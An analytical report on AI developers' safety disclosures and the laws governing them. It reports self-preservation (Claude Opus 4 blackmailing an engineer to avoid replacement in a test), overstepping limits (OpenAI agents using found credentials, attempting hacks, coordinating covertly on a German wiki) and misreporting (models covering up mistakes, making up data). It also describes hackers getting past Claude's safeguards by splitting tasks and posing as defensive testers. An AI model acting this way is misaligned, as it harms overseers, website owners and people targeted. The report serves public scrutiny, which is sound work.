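Simula's summary doesn't identify the missing details, but the SWE-bench results show the kind of gap that can arise. Mythos 5 solved 95.5% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, one of a family of tests made from real software problems. For its checks on memorisation, Anthropic refers readers to the card it published in April for Mythos Preview. That card can explain how Anthropic runs the checks, but it is too old to include the results for Mythos 5.

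The same page reports that Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on another version, SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic describes this version as less exposed to leaked answers but also harder, so a reader can't tell how much of the 15-point difference comes from memorized answers. OpenAI was more helpful in 2023, when it rescored GPT-4's exams to account for memorization.

Simula still judged Anthropic more open about contamination than OpenAI or Google. A customer choosing among the three would therefore learn the most about contamination from Anthropic's card, even though it contained less on the subject than Anthropic's earlier cards.

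## Do announcements of incidents and dangers overstate or understate them?

Most of the disputed documents made a model look safer or more capable than it was. But developers also report alarming test results and incidents, such as a test in which a model blackmails someone or an attack that hackers carried out with a model's help. Critics have accused developers of exaggerating some of these and playing down others.

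### The blackmail test

The best-known passage of Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 has the heading "Opportunistic blackmail". Willison quotes the beginning, in which Anthropic asks the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. Anthropic gave the model emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. It also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, and PC Gamer pointed out that the rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement didn't share the model's values.

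Fortune (2025) explained that Anthropic had left the model only two real options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. The article also quoted Anthropic's statement that the model "generally prefers advancing its self-preservation via ethical means". So the 84% is how often Opus 4 chose blackmail when it had a secret to use and no other way to avoid being replaced. It doesn't measure how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, where such situations are presumably very rare.

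Some headlines gave a different impression. PC Gamer's said that Claude would resort to blackmail in 84% of "rollouts", a technical term for runs of a test, and many readers would have taken the number for a general tendency. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) did mention that the emails were fictional. Fortune called the test "fictional and highly contrived" within days of the launch, so its artificial design was public knowledge. Most of the false impression probably came from headlines and retellings, though Anthropic's word "opportunistic" added to it, since the testers had created the opportunity. OpenAI's TaskRabbit story about GPT-4 had also led readers to overestimate what the model did by itself.

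In June 2025 Anthropic published a follow-up study that also covered other developers' models. According to Fortune (2025), its researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real uses usually offer better alternatives. They also acknowledged that their prompts put many important facts next to each other, and compared this to Chekhov's gun, the principle that a gun shown early in a play should later go off. A model trained on many stories may be doing what the plot seems to require.

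According to Willison, Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real. This counts against the explanation that it was only playing along with an obvious fiction, since you would then expect the opposite. But a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what it has detected, and Anthropic ran this study itself, so the result isn't independent confirmation.

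David Sacks, who served as the Trump administration's top AI adviser, later objected that the researchers behind a study of AI blackmail "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get the behaviour they wanted. His remarks, reported in Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*, seem to be about the follow-up study rather than the system card. Even if the number is right, the model still did what the researchers reported, but the behaviour would have been hard to find, and readers should know that when they judge the risk.

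*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on LessWrong, defends artificial tests but proposes that researchers measure how long it takes people to provoke blackmail from a model. A hypothetical result such as "84% in this scenario, which took a skilled tester three weeks to find" would be much harder to misunderstand than the 84% alone.

### An attack "without substantial human intervention"

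On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes attempts on roughly thirty targets, a small number of them successful. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

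The hackers first built software that divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. A person then entered a target, and Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, it collected passwords, copied data and sorted it by its value to a spy. The hackers approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. Anthropic estimated that they made perhaps four to six such critical decisions per campaign.

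Anthropic said Claude did 80–90% of the work, but has described that work in different ways. In the announcement, the figure referred to "the campaign", while in the full report published the same day it referred to "tactical" work, with people supervising the strategy. In December Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for such dangers, told Congress that the hackers had automated 80–90% of the work that used to require humans.

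CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and that people did it. A figure for AI's share of the whole campaign should include that effort, but a figure for its share of the tactical work can leave it out.

The estimate doesn't seem to measure time either. In one of the report's examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, Claude would have done about 95% of the work in both. Anthropic says it based its analysis on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but doesn't explain how it got a percentage from these.

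Klein described the attack more carefully than the announcement did. He told CyberScoop that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, "but you still need a human operator", which was why Anthropic hadn't called the attack fully automatic. The phrase "without substantial human intervention" is defensible if it refers to the amount of human labour during an attack, but misleading if readers take it to mean that people weren't needed, since people built the system, chose the targets and checked the results.

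Anthropic also described Claude's mistakes more mildly in the announcement than in the full report. In the announcement, it wrote that Claude "occasionally hallucinated credentials" or claimed to have found secret information that was actually public. In the full report, it wrote that Claude "frequently overstated findings". Graham said in his written testimony, in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), that the models "frequently hallucinated", which forced the hackers to spend more time checking. He added that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Anyone who read only the announcement would have thought Claude was a more reliable hacker than Anthropic believed.

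Some readers also got the scale wrong. CyberScoop opened a sceptical article by writing that Anthropic had claimed breaches of "at least 30 different organizations", when Anthropic had claimed about thirty attempts and a handful of successes.

Anthropic made one plain error, first writing that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. The next day it changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", with a note at the bottom of the page. The original wording exaggerated the speed by a factor of hundreds or more. The corrected rate is still faster than a person can type, as Anthropic emphasised, but ordinary scanning software is at least that fast, so speed alone isn't evidence of a new kind of attack.

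### Evidence that outsiders could not check

Security researchers complained most that Anthropic had left out indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or the digital fingerprints of their files. Reports on hacking campaigns usually include these so that other organisations can search their own systems for them. Without these details, defenders can't tell whether the same hackers have attacked them too (Murray, 2025, *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*).

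Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" and that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. The Stack noted that Anthropic hadn't named the open-source tools the hackers used. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had included indicators in its report on another suspected Chinese group that used language models.

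Klein replied that Anthropic was sharing indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it, but didn't want to release them publicly. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. Sharing the indicators answers part of the complaint, because those organisations could protect themselves. It doesn't help a chemical company without such an agreement or let the public check Anthropic's account.

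Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had actually sped up, how often people had stepped in and where the model had failed. Graham answered some of these questions in testimony a month later, but only in general terms.

There is still little independent evidence about the campaign. According to SC Media, security specialists typically look for technical indicators, third-party confirmation and government statements after a claim like this. No victim or government seems to have publicly confirmed the details. Nearly every line of MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, cites the same source, so the entry adds little independent confirmation. This shortage of independent evidence doesn't show that Anthropic's account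 is wrong. Murray, who was wary of some of the claims, still thought that Claude should be able to do many of the tasks described, because they resemble programming.

### Flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic made claims about the ability of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find unknown flaws in software. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Mythos found critical vulnerabilities in internet infrastructure that human programmers had missed for years.

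Claims that a model has found software flaws should eventually be easier to check than claims about espionage, because anyone with the code can examine a flaw once its details are public. Until then, a count of reported flaws means little unless readers also know how many have been confirmed by humans. Anthropic had run into this problem in 2024, when its head of security, Jason Clinton, wrote that an earlier Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". The security researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the bug and the fix in the example. According to The Stack, Clinton answered that he had written the post for "a broad, non-expert audience", though such readers are the least able to spot an invented bug.

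Britain's AISI independently found evidence of a related ability in Mythos Preview. The model was the first to finish the institute's 32-step network range, a practice network that a model has to break into and work its way through, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, if attempts are independent, an attacker who can try five times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. This supports the broader claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. But the range doesn't test whether a model can discover previously unknown flaws, and staff on a real network might notice the attack and stop it.

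### Does a motive make a warning false?

Warnings like these have led critics to accuse AI companies of frightening people for their own benefit. Daily Sabah reported in June 2026 that Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and argued that it wanted government regulation in order to sideline its competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had said of the espionage report that Anthropic was "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. When US senator Chris Murphy reacted to the report with alarm, LeCun told him that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture".

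When OpenAI and Anthropic both talked about a possible slowdown in AI development while preparing to sell shares to the public, Gary Marcus, an academic and critic of AI hype, said this "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". Sacks thinks the companies exaggerate the danger, while Marcus doubts that they are willing to do anything about it. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, objected that talk of future dangers distracts from present ones, such as surveillance and job losses.

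Other observers think the companies can be both sincere and self-interested. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes many of these views are "very genuinely held" but doesn't want companies to form "a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, thinks the companies really are worried, but she finds the timing of their calls to slow down "very suspicious" because cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them. Both spoke to Tom's Hardware for *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

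Even if the worst suspicions about motive were right, they wouldn't show that a particular warning was false. Someone who sells burglar alarms has a reason to tell you about break-ins on your street. It would be sensible to check with the neighbours, but the break-ins may still have happened.

When a company's word is the only evidence, its motives should affect how much we rely on it. This justifies caution about the 80–90% estimate, which only Anthropic can check, but not dismissing AISI's result on the network range. The critics have interests too. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave away its Llama models and stood to lose from rules against open models.

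It also isn't clear that frightening people helps an AI company's business. In June 2026 the White House cited national security when it banned Anthropic from releasing its models to people who weren't US citizens, though it later withdrew the ban. The espionage report was about Anthropic's own product helping spies after its safeguards had failed, which would not obviously attract customers.

Events in 2026 made the general warning harder to dismiss. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that by September, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all carried out hacks. So AI agents can attack real systems with little human direction, and they have sometimes done it when nobody asked. This weakens the argument that such dangers were invented to impress investors or regulators, though it doesn't confirm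 Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign.

### OpenAI's agents and the government websites

The same series of incidents also drew the opposite complaint, that a developer was making serious events sound trivial. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways during training and testing. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI said it did not consider any of this a breach. A spokesperson said the activity OpenAI had examined by then was mostly "routine research tasks", such as looking up information on public web pages.

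Journalists used stronger words in their headlines. Moon's article for Engadget was titled *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (2026), and the CBS News headline *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) continued with "after going rogue".

Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, had investigated independently. The Associated Press covered its findings alongside OpenAI's disclosure, in a report by Huamani and Burke (2026), *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* adds details from the New York Times:

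| Website | OpenAI's position | What others reported |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Models accessed public information, with no use of SEC credentials and no sign of a compromise | Agents posted public SEC information on an online forum. The SEC knew of no unauthorised access to nonpublic information |
| Census Bureau | Models accessed public data | An agent used login credentials it had found online. The Commerce Department said the data was public |
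| Education Department's civil rights office | Still investigating | Transluce found a rudimentary hacking attempt, which failed. The department found no evidence of any impact |

The agencies' statements largely support OpenAI's account of the outcome. No agency reported that an agent had obtained private data or changed anything, so "infiltrated" seems too strong.

"Routine research tasks" is too mild for some of what the agents did, though. OpenAI's denial about credentials covers the SEC, but the agent that used a login it had found was looking for Census data. How serious that was depends on whose login it was and whether the owner had meant to share it. Most people still wouldn't call it routine, and certainly not an attempt to hack a civil rights office. Transluce said agents had used sites in unintended ways and sometimes broken explicit usage policies. It also found rogue activity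 aimed at other federal agencies and at websites in five states, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

OpenAI did say "most" rather than "all", but readers learn little from that about the rest. If OpenAI had reviewed 20,000 cases and 99% were routine, 200 would not have been, and the public would mainly want to know about those. OpenAI did reveal that it had notified "dozens" of organisations whose security controls its models might have bypassed, or whose websites they might have disrupted. It cautioned that a notification didn't mean there had been a security incident.

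The two sides were also judging different things. OpenAI's statements about breaches concern what the agents got, which matters most to the agencies. People worried about AI escaping human control care more about what the agents tried to do, because even a failed break-in that does no damage to a website is evidence about how the model behaves.

### Not a breach, so not disclosed?

A stronger case against OpenAI concerns what it hadn't disclosed earlier. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board and that the company stayed quiet about it for weeks. Two days later, Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that the agents had communicated without permission on more than ten other websites, citing data they had reviewed and six sets of independent investigators. They wrote that the activity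 fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam.

The same day, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) used much harsher language in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing the agents of "hijacking public websites to coordinate rogue operations". Reuters' comparison with spam describes the harm to the websites better, but Blumenthal was right that there had been more of this activity than OpenAI had disclosed.

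Later in September OpenAI acknowledged that its models had also hacked an Australian government website. The hack, on 18 June, was clearly a breach. Altman said that OpenAI hadn't worked as fast as it would like because it had to search huge activity logs and then deal with the affected organisations, and that it was prioritising by severity.

OpenAI defended its silence about the wiki by saying that the industry has no clear standard for reporting odd behaviour by an AI system, particularly when it doesn't amount to a conventional security breach (eSecurity Planet, *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*). That is a fair point about the rules, since computer security's long-established ideas of what a victim needs to know weren't written for software that acts on its own. But OpenAI could have told people what it had found without an industry standard. On 16 September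 it said that it would start reporting misalignment whether or not anyone's security had failed, and it disclosed six cases in which models had covered up mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet without permission.

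## When is a misleading safety statement unlawful?

The law restricts what AI developers can say about safety, even if OpenAI is right that the industry has no clear standard for reporting odd behaviour by AI systems. Since January 2026, California has banned frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Older American laws on advertising and selling shares also apply to AI companies. Each law covers only some subjects or audiences, so a developer can mislead many readers without breaking any of these laws.

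### What California banned

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It made California the first state with a law specifically about frontier AI safety and transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Frontier developers may not make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*). Large frontier developers also may not make such a statement about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A developer is "frontier" if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and "large" if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

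A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. GPT-4's bar exam percentile and Astra's puzzle score have nothing to do with such risks, so the ban wouldn't cover them however misleading they were. It probably wouldn't cover Altman's claim to have "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental-health problems either, because people in crisis are harmed in separate incidents.

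The ban doesn't apply to a statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators amended the bill to add this exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or $1 million about every 12 minutes, based on figures in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). The penalty applies only to large developers, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers.

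### A duty to publish a summary

SB 53 also sets a deadline, which the White House and Seoul commitments lacked. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can publish all this in a system card.

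Developers would find it harder to avoid a report by relabeling a model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google might have claimed this exception for its "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the claim would have been weak once every free user had the model. OpenAI's description of GPT-4.1 as "not a frontier model" wouldn't have settled whether it needed a report, because the legal test is how much computing went into training, not how the model ranks.

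SB 53 does not clearly require a summary to explain why test results mean a model is safe. Stein-Perlman complained in 2025 that developers reported results without this explanation. Developers can also redact their reports to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

The law's incident rules would have done little to help critics who wanted to hear about OpenAI's agents sooner. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Most of the definition covers death, injury or catastrophe, although it also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. The agents' use of a German wiki as a message board probably doesn't meet that definition. Even if it did, the report would be exempt from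 the state's public records law.

### How a true statement could break the ban

SB 53 bans misleading statements as well as false ones, so a developer can't defend itself just by showing that a statement was true. The Attorney General would still have a lot to prove.

Suppose a developer writes in a launch post, "In our tests, the model gave no usable help with nerve agents." The statement is true of the published tests, but the tested version refused nearly every question about chemistry. Another team later removed the refusals, and the model produced a workable plan.

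Chemical weapons are clearly within the law's subject matter. The Attorney General would have to show, perhaps with press coverage or a survey, that readers took the sentence to be about what the model could do. The misleading part would also have to be "material", which SB 53 doesn't define. A court would probably borrow a test from other areas of law and ask whether the missing fact would have mattered to a reasonable reader, which it surely would have here.

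The developer's best defense would be the exception, which protects only statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith. If the post's writer knew about the second test, it would be hard to argue good faith. If the writer didn't know, the statement might meet that condition, but a court could still find it unreasonable to publish such a claim without asking the other team. A careless developer could therefore be liable without intending to mislead anyone. In this respect the ban is broader than paltering, which requires knowledge.

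Proving any of this would require internal documents, which the Attorney General can demand but outside critics almost never have. SB 53 also protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a violation, which gives the state another way to learn what a company knew.

Anthropic's miscounted staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 would be a harder case. The parties could argue about whether automated research falls within the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and Anthropic could point to the caveats in its system card.

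A ban like this may also lead developers to say less. A lawyer might advise a company not to discuss catastrophic risk in interviews and launch posts, where it has no duty to do so. The company would still have to publish its report, but far fewer people would read that than the interviews and posts.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* described this as OpenAI's first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". It added that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

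Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop the model from going rogue, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. According to Fortune (2026), the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods.

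OpenAI had added other safeguards. Its *Cyber Safety* page describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and using automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. These measures protect against malicious users, but the Midas Project was asking about safeguards against a misaligned model. If OpenAI read its framework correctly, "activating the associated safeguards" was true. If the Midas Project was right, the phrase would mislead readers into thinking OpenAI had done everything its framework required.

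Under SB 53, a developer's conduct may matter more than its statements. A large developer faces a penalty for failing to comply with its own framework, and the good-faith exception covers only statements. So if a court preferred the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's framework, OpenAI couldn't escape liability for the missing safeguards by showing that it had honestly misunderstood the framework, though an honest mistake might reduce the penalty. A claim that OpenAI had misled readers would be weaker, because it had published its interpretation in the same report.

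OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and benefits from the ambiguity. SB 53 lets each developer set most of its own standards, so a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that companies are writing the standards they are graded against. The law does require a developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, but whether OpenAI changed its framework or only explained it is also in dispute.

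California doesn't appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity incidents. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), refers to monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws but doesn't mention SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

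### The reasonable consumer

Federal consumer law covers far more subjects than SB 53, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices in almost any kind of business. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices or conduct. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

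The FTC judges the net impression of the whole advertisement. Its policy statement says that accurate information in the text may not cure a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. A caveat deep in a system card therefore may not correct a misleading launch post. If a company aims a statement at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. This makes a technical passage written for specialists harder to challenge as deceptive than a video for the public.

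Google's Gemini video resembles a 1960s television commercial in which Colgate-Palmolive's shaving cream seemed to soften sandpaper so well that a razor could shave it at once. The "sandpaper" was plexiglass covered with sand. In 1965 the Supreme Court agreed with the FTC that the commercial was deceptive because viewers thought they were watching a real test. It would have been deceptive even if the cream could do what Colgate-Palmolive claimed. Google's defence that Gemini's responses were real is weak for the same reason, despite the disclaimer.

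Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5 would also be vulnerable to an FTC claim, because the impression that Fable never secretly held back could easily affect whether someone paid for it. The disclosure on page 13 of the system card would help Anthropic only if ordinary customers were likely to see it. In practice, the FTC would have little reason to pursue the matter after the apology and the change two days later.

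The claim that Astra is "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" is harder to classify. Advertisers can make boasts that nobody takes literally, but they need a reasonable basis for a claim that sounds measurable. OpenAI published alignment scores for Astra and three competing models further down the same post, so at least some readers would have taken the claim as a measurement.

Regulators have challenged accuracy figures from smaller AI companies. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, though independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. In 2024 the Attorney General of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised a very low rate of severe hallucinations in its software for hospitals. The company agreed to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them. Critics wanted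 roughly the same explanation for OpenAI's 4.2% figure for Astra.

### What the FTC and the states are investigating

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The probe concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The agency had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

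Two weeks later the FTC subpoenaed both companies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* repeats an Axios report, based on an unnamed source, that the FTC wants documents about safety incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials and content about privacy policies. The marketing materials could include launch posts, but there is no public sign that the FTC is examining system cards. It may be much more interested in what the companies' agents did than in how the companies described their models.

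Eight state lawsuits come closer to the disputes over safety reports. On 14 October, states including Iowa and Arizona sued OpenAI separately under their consumer protection laws. Most of the allegations concern harm to children and vulnerable users, but the states also claim that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. They will have to identify what OpenAI said about its testing and what ordinary users took it to mean. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states want penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had introduced age-specific protections and would keep improving its safeguards.

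Florida had sued OpenAI in June, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. A coalition of advocacy groups is also suing Anthropic and other developers, but Moran says the suit is about knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, not how the companies presented them. By November 2026 no court or regulator appeared to have penalised a frontier developer over a system card.

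### Silence and half-truths in securities law

Investors have their own protection against misleading statements, and a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners*, distinguishes silence from half-truths. A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulphur heavy fuel oil, which an international rule was due to restrict in shipping from 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule with investors. When the company announced in 2018 that customers were using less of its storage, its share price fell by about 41%, and Moab, an investor, sued.

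The Court ruled unanimously that pure silence doesn't violate Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the fraud rule that Moab had relied on, even when another regulation required the company to speak. Rule 10b-5(b) covers false statements and half-truths, which are true as far as they go but leave out something critical. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared silence to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

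Under this test, a publicly traded developer that releases a model without any safety report has only been silent. If it announces that it has "completed testing for dangerous capabilities" but omits that the model failed, it has told a half-truth. Investors suing under the rule must also prove that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was, that the statement mattered to a reasonable investor, and that it caused them to lose money. A claim over a flattering benchmark comparison might fail on the last two points if the correct figures were already public, since professional investors can be expected to find them.

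Taken alone, *Macquarie* could encourage developers to publish less. SB 53 counters this by requiring them to publish something about catastrophic risk, and what a listed company publishes can then be challenged as a half-truth.

The rule also applies to private companies when they sell shares, but listing on a stock exchange greatly increases the number of investors who might sue. Google's parent company and Meta have been listed for many years, and SpaceX, which owns the maker of Grok, went public in June 2026. Anthropic filed for its share offering on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026) and began trading on the Nasdaq in November, valued at about $2 trillion. OpenAI is preparing to go public.

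### What Anthropic told investors

A company selling shares for the first time faces stricter rules for its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, than for a system card. Investors who bought shares can sue if the company left out a material fact that the rules required, and they don't have to prove that it intended to deceive them. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* in 2015 that a company may be liable even for a sincere opinion if it omits facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. "We believe this model is safe" could therefore be misleading if the company had hardly tested the model.

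Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its 335-page IPO filing to risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes warnings that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models could "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail. Anthropic also wrote that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

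Lawyers have good reason to include such warnings, since investors can't easily claim that a company hid a danger described in its prospectus. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that Anthropic was still "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary business matters. A long list of risks can seem to downplay the gravest ones because it presents chip shortages and human extinction in the same format, usually with no estimate of how likely either is.

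A warning can also be a half-truth if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warned investors its safeguards might be "inadvertently disabled", when its filters against bioweapons help had already been off for contractors for eleven months. Anthropic had disclosed this publicly in August, so investors would find it hard to argue that the company had concealed it. The same warning would be much riskier legally for a company that had not disclosed the lapse.

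Chief executive Dario Amodei made a firmer promise on the day of the listing, writing that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic wouldn't slow frontier development on its own and wanted most of its proposed measures to apply across the industry. The two are compatible, because a company can delay an unsafe model without agreeing to slow down while its rivals don't. Still, some people will have taken Amodei's statement as a promise to slow down even if rivals didn't. Courts often treat broad promises like this as too vague for investors to rely on, so this one would probably cause legal trouble only if Anthropic knew at the time that it was doing something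 different.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that the state's attorney general could sue large developers for failing to submit reports or making false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted this difference when both laws were still bills. Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

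In the European Union, developers must give regulators much more information, but they don't have to publish most of it. Under the AI Act, a company with one of the most capable general-purpose models must test it, reduce any risks serious enough to affect society as a whole, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice describes a detailed safety report for that office. Signatories must publish a summary of the report only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

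Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion. The Commission can fine a company for giving it misleading information in reply to a formal request, but that rule doesn't cover public statements. A company could send the AI Office a complete and candid report and still publish a misleading launch post without breaking that rule.

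European consumer law does cover the launch post. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company misleads consumers if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer into a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, "even if the information is factually correct". The directive protects only consumers, so a hospital or bank that chose a model because of a misleading safety claim would have to rely on other laws.

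## How good is the documentation across developers, and what has changed?

These laws leave developers a lot of freedom in how they describe their safety tests to the public. Researchers have written their own reporting standards and compared several companies' reports against them, which helps distinguish one developer's gaps from those common to all.

### Three reports and one checklist

STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 items cover six subjects: the threat the test addresses, how the testers built and graded it, how they got the model to do its best, how the model scored, how people scored, and what the developer concluded. Some items are alternatives, so a developer that uses software to grade the answers has to describe different things from one that uses people.

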